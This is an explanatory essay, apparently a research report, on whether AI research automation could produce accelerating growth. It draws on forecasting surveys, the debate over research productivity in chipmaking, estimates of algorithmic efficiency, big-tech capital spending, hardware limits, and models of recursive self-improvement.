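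The bias affects questions about when something will happen, like the one about the mathematics medal, but not questions about what a score will be on a given date, since those are all answered on that date. The institute's benchmark questions were of the second kind, so the bias can't explain its finding. But other forecasts with fixed dates have missed in both directions. In a survey for 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, participants predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it was 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

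### Questions without a track record

These grades do not cover the second half of the claim, that machines will take over the work of improving machines and that progress will then speed up. This has never happened, so no one has a record of predicting it, and researchers can only be asked what they expect. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed authors at the main AI conferences about the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, a majority thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

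The same survey shows how unstable such opinions are. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060.

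A survey of this kind shows that the intelligence explosion is not a fringe idea among AI researchers and that they disagree widely about it, but it can't show whether they are right. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores might carry over to forecasting an intelligence explosion, though nobody has been able to check, and publishing machine learning papers is a different skill from either kind of forecasting.

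Forecasts are easier to test when they include a date and a definition. In January 2026 the METR staff member gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, with no humans needed for either the ideas or the work. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 was released the staff member felt that 10% was about right again. If the year ends without full automation, that won't show the forecast was wrong, since a 10% forecast implies that outcome nine times out of ten. It would take many such forecasts, made over many years, to show whether the forecasters are reliable.

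## The growing research effort behind the curves

A steady rate of progress may depend on a growing number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. The four economists used a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

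Research productivity here means the percentage improvement per researcher. The number of researchers is the main chip companies' spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million when such a worker costs $100,000 has 100 "effective researchers", whatever its actual headcount. This method should also allow for differences in ability, because less able people earn less and so count for less.

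From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady logarithmic rate of about 35% a year, doubling every two years. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.7% a year, doubling about every ten years. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. If 100 researchers produced the 35% growth in 1971, 1,800 would have been needed in 2014, and each researcher's contribution would have fallen from 0.35 percentage points to about 0.02.

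The same figures give a rough idea of what a constant workforce would have achieved, if progress depends only on the total amount of research done. A workforce frozen at its 1971 size would have put in 43 years of work by 2014. The real industry, with its growing staff, had done that much by about 1991, and nearly six times as much by 2014. The frozen workforce would therefore have reached the chips of 1991 in 2014, after ten doublings instead of almost 22. Chips would still have improved about 1,200-fold, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight by 2014. The assumption is crude, since some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones however many people are working, so the extra staff probably sped up progress by less than this estimate suggests.

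### Disputes over the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Both assumptions fit the same curve. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* likewise asks why the percentage scale should be the benchmark.

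In a reply published with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They said they were studying how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the choice of unit does not affect that question, which depends only on the growth rate and the number of researchers. Their objection therefore applies to the paper's title and to popular claims that the world is running out of ideas, but not to the finding about exponential growth.

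Transistors are the only one of Bloom and colleagues' case studies in which output actually grew exponentially, so the others are less useful here. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so they measured medical progress in years of life instead of percentages. Guzey and colleagues point out that if researchers choose a unit that makes progress look steady, measured productivity has to fall whenever the workforce grows. Crop yields also rose linearly, but Bloom and colleagues still measured their growth in percentages. They replied, fairly, that if even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still.

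The figure of 18 is sensitive to its assumptions. Bloom and colleagues got 8 when they excluded the companies' research on products other than semiconductors. Starting from 8, Guzey and colleagues apply three hypothetical adjustments in turn. If half of the remaining research concerned other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the factor drops to 4. If the most talented people also left for software, so that the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas, it drops to 1. If ageing companies also made it twice as hard to get an idea into production, it drops to one half.

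Wages might not capture a loss of talent on that scale. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average man with a degree. But Guzey and colleagues offer the calculation as a test of robustness, and they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The last two adjustments also concern why each researcher achieved less, and the industry still needed more people even if the reason was that its companies had become slow. The first two adjustments alone leave a fourfold increase, which would mean that effort doubled every 21 or 22 years.

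The estimates for the whole economy are less reliable. Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Recessions and badly run markets affect this measure too much for it to track technology. It fell slightly in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970.

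This weakness matters because a single technology can get harder to improve while new technologies keep arriving. Bloom said in an interview that individual areas seem bound to slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Kurzweil's chain of technologies relies on enough of them appearing. The transistor data cover only one technology in that chain, so they can't settle the question.

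The chip data count against an older theory of growth. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers keeps an economy growing at a constant rate, and doubling their number doubles the rate. Charles Jones, one of the four authors, had already shown in the 1990s that research effort was rising fast while growth was not. Defenders of the theory answered that the extra researchers might be working on extra products, so that each product had no more researchers than before. The chip data rule that out for at least one important product. Romer said in 2018 that he thought Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

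### How fast AI software improves

For AI software, research effort should be compared with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But this measures only progress at reproducing a small, old model.

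For newer models, researchers usually estimate how much the extra compute should have raised capability and attribute the rest of the gain to better algorithms. Suppose a new model used four times as much compute as an old one but performs as well as the old method would have with 12 times as much. Researchers would then estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient. Economists calculate total factor productivity in much the same way. The weakness of both methods is that the remainder includes every improvement that nobody measured separately.

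Cunningham and colleagues list four sets of estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates by Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) cover the whole process, including the later training that makes a model useful. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), estimated pretraining gains separately for small models and for frontier models, the largest of their time.

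| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 3.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 16-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months | 27-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 43-fold |
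| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10-fold | 4 months | 1,000-fold |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different things. One that covers only pretraining, for example, leaves out new ways of training a model to reason. That can't explain the gap between the last two rows, which both cover the whole process. A more likely cause is that little is known about how much compute went into models released since 2024, so analysts have to guess. If they guess a third of the true amount, the model's algorithms look three times as efficient as they are.

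Better data can also look like better algorithms. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers have learned to filter the text they train on, which is probably a one-time gain. They also spend heavily on material for the later stages of training. Where people write or check that material, some of the measured improvement in software comes from human work that isn't included in a count of AI researchers. There are almost no estimates of how much developers spend on this material.

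### Improvements that need more compute

The difference between Gundlach's two rates suggests that part of the progress in algorithms depended on larger computers. On a logarithmic scale, small models gained 44% as much each year as models at the frontier.

The usual calculation can't represent this, because it treats capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. A tenfold better algorithm is then worth the same as ten times the compute, whatever the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

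capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. When both are 10, either formula gives a capability of 100. If researchers raise A to 100 while compute, T, stays at 10, the usual formula gives 1,000, but the alternative still gives 100 because the better algorithm has no effect until someone buys more compute. If T also rises to 100, both formulas give 10,000, so data from a period when algorithms and compute grew together can fit either one.

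Small models did improve, so the truth lies somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results rule out the usual formula, but they mention another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because their models kept getting larger and they had little reason to look for others. A company whose compute stopped growing might then search for different methods and find them. Existing data can't show how well that search would go, because frontier compute has not stopped growing.

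### The return to software research

Once both growth rates are known, the return to research is easy to calculate:

return to research = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The formula uses logarithmic rates and applies when efficiency grows steadily. For Bloom's transistor figures, it gives 35 ÷ 6.7, or about 5. Despite this high return, chips never improved themselves, because transistors don't do chip research. Models of self-sustaining growth therefore need other quantities as well.

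For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. However, the efficiency gains in the table imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1 if effort triples, and between 0.6 and 3.3 if it only doubles.

If the return is 1 and progress at any moment is proportional to effort, a constant research effort makes efficiency grow in a straight line. After three years, efficiency would be 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 27 times if effort kept tripling each year. If efficiency is instead growing tenfold a year while effort triples, a constant effort would produce a 21-fold gain in three years rather than a 1,000-fold one. In both cases, progress would remain rapid for a while but would no longer be exponential. Two earlier studies of software research, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and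 Ho, 2024) and one by Eth and Davidson (2025), also estimated that progress would slow under a constant effort unless AI itself began to contribute.

Outsiders can't see much of the companies' research effort. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but that includes salespeople and lawyers. Research also uses compute for experiments. Growth in effort should therefore be an average of the growth rates of staff and compute, weighted by how much the companies spend on each, and outsiders don't know those shares. If staff doubles every year and compute grows 3.3-fold, total effort grows 2.8-fold if staff accounts for a third of spending and 2.4-fold if it accounts for two thirds. If efficiency triples every year, the return is 1.1 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Uncertainty about the shares matters less than the disagreement over how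 fast efficiency is growing.

A harder problem is that staff and compute have grown together. If both triple every year, a theory that credits all progress to researchers fits the past as well as one that credits it all to compute. But the theories make different predictions for when only one input grows, as it would if millions of AI researchers were added to a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to separate the effects of labour and compute by looking at how companies respond when the price of compute changes relative to wages, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

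Even a precise estimate of the return to research effort would come from research that people did. To apply it to machines, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that efficiency depends only on the total. This lets them use the human record to predict the effect of automated research, but nothing in that record tests the assumption. The transistor data show that the industry needed 18 times as much research effort and that people supplied it, but not whether machines could have.

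Newer data will include some research done by machines. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anyone who measures research effort by counting staff will miss this contribution and overestimate how much progress each additional researcher brings.

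## The money, chips and electricity behind the growth

Much of the growth in AI came from companies spending more on computation. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. It also measured three factors behind the growth for the largest models since 2018. This table shows each factor's share of the growth, calculated using logarithms because the factors multiply.

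| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | about two fifths |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | just over a quarter |

The factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors.

Faster chips usually cost more, so the table doesn't separate the effect of higher spending from that of better technology. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, higher spending accounts for about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation for the rest. Spending's share is nearer 70% at the rates Genewein and colleagues use, 2.5 for investment and 1.5 for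 hardware.

The computing power of clusters that train frontier models grows about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Rahman found that chips do about 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year, so the electricity these clusters need should grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose cluster draws 100 megawatts today would need roughly 1,500 megawatts in five years, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

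Longer training runs can't add to compute growth for many more years. Epoch AI projects that, on current trends, the longest run would last a year by around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. It considers runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 for this reason. If runs stopped getting longer, the 3.6-fold growth a year in the table would fall to 2.4-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

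### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
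| Meta | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 210 | at least 640 | 720–740 |

The four companies' third-quarter spending was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The midpoint of the 2026 plans is 2.9 times that, an increase of about 70% a year. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* cites a Financial Times count of $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total is slightly higher because he includes some leases. Both counts include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion, and AWS also does a great deal of ordinary computing.

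None of the four had given a total for 2027 by the end of October, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Colette Kress of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest cloud companies, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, tracks nine companies, four of them Chinese. Its figures imply about $465 billion in 2025, $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Even in this forecast, growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027.

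### Why the spending trend has to slow

Suppose the four companies' spending keeps growing 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, and US output grows 5% a year, including inflation, from $32 trillion in 2026.

| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 2.3% |
| 2027 | 1.2 | 3.7% |
| 2028 | 2.1 | 6.0% |
| 2029 | 3.6 | 9.7% |
| 2030 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 2031 | 10.4 | 25% |
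| 2034 | 50.9 | 108% |

On this trend, spending would pass 5% of US output in 2028 and 20% in 2031, and exceed all of it by 2034. Some of the money goes abroad, so US output is only a point of comparison, but even if the limit were twice as high, spending would reach it less than a year and a half later. Slower growth would make more difference: at 40% a year, spending would pass 5% in 2029 and 20% in 2034.

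When spending on compute grows faster than the economy, its share of the economy rises. That share must stay well below 100% because people also need food and housing, so spending must eventually slow to the economy's growth rate. With Genewein and colleagues' rate for hardware, compute would then still grow exponentially, but by about 1.6-fold a year instead of almost fourfold, and it would double about every 18 months instead of about every six.

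If AI raised the economy's growth rate from 5% to 30%, investment in AI could grow 30% a year without taking a larger share of the economy. Without such an effect, the past decade's growth in AI partly reflects a one-time shift of money from other uses.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn improves with the compute that researchers spend on experiments, though ideas may get harder to find. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates from about 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this means that the two growth rates are proportional:

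future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

These are logarithmic rates. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, an AI system with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be longer at 80% reliability, seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

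As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained every size with much the same methods. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope linking compute to the horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

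The 2033 date now looks too late. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, at most 3.4 doublings short of a working month of about 167 hours. Even at METR's original pace of 207 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon by early 2028, roughly when growth starts to slow in OpenAI's projection. Under the same forecasting model, the slowdown would therefore delay longer horizons much more than the one-month horizon. The rule of proportionality could still be right even if the 2033 date is wrong.

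The rule also depends on the main model's assumption that only compute limits progress in algorithms, and that extra researchers, human or artificial, therefore make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption excludes a runaway improvement in software, so their result isn't evidence against one. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because companies would put more work into algorithms. Whitfill later wrote, in a joint note for METR, that the evidence for bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that he couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

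### When money can't buy compute quickly

Compute growth can slow before the money runs out. A server needs memory chips as well as processors, and a data centre needs a grid connection and local permits. The servers can't start work until all of these are in place. If memory is the scarce part, doubling a company's budget may only raise the price of memory.

Some signs of scarcity appeared in 2026. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, partly to secure infrastructure. The price of computing had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* When prices rise, spending grows faster than the computing it buys. A company that spends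 70% more at prices 30% higher gets only about 31% more computing.

The shortage may not have lasted. By December, when The Information published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), it was also reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rates could have fallen because supply had caught up or because demand had weakened, and the two causes would affect investment in 2027 very differently.

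### Whether revenue can pay for the next round

Todd describes a flywheel in which customers pay for useful AI, developers spend the money on more compute, and the compute makes AI more useful. The leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. If this growth continued, investors would not have to finance the build-out for long.

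Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company published them in a prospectus for US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The $80.7 billion loss reported for that half-year is misleading because most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss, which excludes the change in the notes' value, was $693 million.

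Growth then slowed. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

Figures for OpenAI come mostly from leaks and investor presentations, and they disagree. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Information put the operating loss at $10.9 billion and the Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion. In September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but the actual figure was about $50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary, attributes the difference to sales that belonged partly to OpenAI's partners. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at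 About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no growth in the next two months. Comparisons with Anthropic are also unreliable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

The two developers together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, an eighth of what the four large companies invested. This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because servers last for years and also earn money from other customers. AWS had sales of $125.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) reports that it added around $147 billion of property and equipment in the same period. Some cloud revenue also comes indirectly from investors. OpenAI has agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight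 years, and it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. When it pays AWS with money raised from investors, the payment looks like customer demand in Amazon's accounts.

The large companies have paid for most of the build-out with money from older businesses such as advertising and retail. That money is running short, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Growth in some of the older businesses has also slowed, in some cases because customers are switching to AI, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Investors can change their minds faster than the companies can cut all their costs. Anthropic alone has $518 billion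 of computing commitments that it largely can't cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

Revenue, like investment, is limited by the size of the economy, because customers pay out of what the economy produces. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, or 0.3% of US output. If this revenue grew fourfold every year, it would approach a fifth of US output by 2029. Strong revenue can therefore sustain the spending trend for several more years, but the trend can't continue indefinitely unless output rises too.

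### Building the hardware without people

Most of this money ends up paying for human work. Electricians wire data centres, construction crews build chip factories and power stations, and miners dig the copper that these projects use. If construction spending grew 70% a year and still needed as many workers per dollar, construction would need 14 times as many people after five years.

Automation has gone furthest where the work is repetitive and the surroundings are controlled. In modern chip factories, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers from machine to machine, and some large mines use driverless trucks. Technicians still install and repair the equipment. People do most of the work on building sites, which are much harder for robots because they change from day to day.

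An AI system without human help would need new hardware just to maintain its computing power. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. If machines wore out at that rate, about a sixth would need replacing each year before computing power could grow. Equipment often outlasts the life accountants assign it, but it would still need replacing eventually.

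In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, including a copy of its own instructions. If robots could do every job needed to make more robots, from mining to chipmaking, their numbers could in principle grow exponentially for as long as energy and materials lasted. With a doubling time of two years, 1,000 robots would become 32,000 in ten years. Robots already help to assemble other robots, but assembly is a small part of the work, and the motors, bearings and chips come from long chains of suppliers that employ people.

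This kind of growth can continue with a fixed human workforce only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking towards zero, so automating most of the chain isn't enough. Suppose a workforce can produce 1,000 robots a year by doing all the work itself. If machines take over 90% of the work, the same people can produce 10,000 a year, and if machines take over 99%, 100,000. After each increase, output levels off until machines take over more of the remaining work.

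AI could speed up construction long before robots can do all of it. It could design better robots, plan building work and direct human crews, and a profitable AI company would have the money to hire more workers. Growth would then depend less on human judgement but just as much on human labour. Software can also improve without new chips, and a developer can copy a better program in minutes, while a chip factory takes years to build. AI software could therefore improve rapidly well before robots can build the hardware, provided the research doesn't need ever more compute.

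## Economic models of growth that feeds itself

Whether AI could keep improving with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of researchers depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Kurzweil put this idea into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He used two quantities, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W:

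V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. In the first equation, speed is proportional to knowledge. In the second, computers that are twice as fast produce knowledge twice as fast. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge, so knowledge and computing speed both grow exponentially.

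This result assumes that returns never diminish, so the thousandth advance takes no more computation than the first and adds just as much speed. Kurzweil thought this was conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. He worked out what would happen if returns increased, but not if they fell, as Bloom and colleagues later found they had for chips. His equations also assume that computers produce all the knowledge, although human engineers did most of the work behind the data he was explaining.

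His second version includes human input again, in the form of money. He multiplies V in the second equation by the resources that society spends on computing, which he assumes also grow exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge then rises over time, which he calls "double exponential" growth. But the acceleration comes from the growth in resources, which he takes as given. If resources stopped growing, knowledge would grow only at the ordinary exponential rate. He also offers a version that accelerates without extra resources, but he supports it with an argument about the value of networks such as the internet, not with any measurement of research.

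### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

A single equation covers the case Kurzweil left out as well as the ones he considered:

dA/dt = A^φ

Suppose technology grows according to dA/dt = A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ is an elasticity. When A rises by 1%, new advances arrive φ% faster. Starting from A = 1 at t = 0, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)² for φ = 0.5, A = e^t for φ = 1, and A = 1/(1 − t/2)² for φ = 1.5.

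| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | no value |

With φ = 0.5, technology never stops improving, but its percentage growth rate has halved by time 2. With φ = 1.5, the growth rate has doubled by time 1, and technology becomes infinite at time 2. Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1.

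Growth can still look exponential for a long time if φ is close to 1. While the exponential doubles 14.4 times, technology doubles 13.8 times if φ is 0.99 and 15.2 times if φ is 1.01, and no measurement of AI is precise enough to distinguish these. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, φ is well below 1 in chipmaking and other traditional industries, and exponential growth there has relied on a growing research effort. If φ is 0.5 and research effort grows by 10% a year, technology ends up growing by about 20% a year. Once the effort stops growing, progress slows as in the first column.

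### The premise Good left out

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that if people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, and so more intelligent than itself. Each new machine can then do the same. Yet all three columns of the table could describe machines that design ever better machines.

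Each machine in the chain is better than the last, but the improvements could shrink. If the first machine improves on its designer by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers therefore adds a premise, the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% better than the one before, the hundredth is almost 14,000 times as good as the original.

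Under this premise, how intelligence grows over time depends on how long each generation takes to design. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential. If each machine also works 10% faster than the last, the design times shrink to 0.91 years, 0.83 years and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 11 years. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, with first discussing this kind of hyperbolic growth in self-improving machines, in 1985. But if each generation is harder to design and takes 10% longer than the last, intelligence grows linearly, by a tenth of its starting level each year.

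The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether there is any good reason to accept the proportionality thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his reply notes that Chalmers argues for it only briefly, and that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022 while computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Nobody can check that last claim exactly, because intelligence has no unit. Chalmers's thesis is also about how intelligence affects design, not how hardware affects intelligence. Thorstad's stronger point is that Chalmers's argument relies mostly on this thesis, which has little evidence behind it.

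### The loop inside AI research

Cunningham and colleagues replace "intelligence" with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Their diagram of AI research uses arrows to connect algorithmic efficiency (A), AI capabilities (C) and the rate at which researchers improve algorithms (Ȧ). Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements, which raise A again. A separate arrow runs directly from A to Ȧ, because existing algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, whoever is looking for it.

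Each arrow has an elasticity. For example, ε(C,A) is the percentage gain in capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of the loop, and adding up the loops gives the total feedback. With people and compute held fixed, progress accelerates if

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

The total plays the same role as φ. Growth slows down if the total is below 1 and is exponential if it is exactly 1. Kurzweil's first model has a single loop with two elasticities of 1, so its total is 1 and its growth is exponential.

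If ε(Ȧ,A) is 0.2, ε(C,A) is 1.5 and ε(Ȧ,C) is 0.4, the total is 0.2 + (1.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that ε(Ȧ,C) rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. People could still be doing much of the research at that point. The threshold depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds, not on whether AI has reached full automation or human-level intelligence.

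### Fifteen percent per point

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues use their combined measure of research effort, which turns the condition into a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They use their estimate of 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the last number, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and the ECI, so it assumes that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as more compute does. The response of effort to capability is unknown and must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each ECI point.

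Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 ECI points. If each point raised research effort by the threshold rate of 15%, measured logarithmically, those points would triple research effort. AI's contribution would then replace the threefold yearly growth in effort that companies now get by adding staff and computers.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort only 1.9-fold, so progress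 would slow unless people kept adding inputs.

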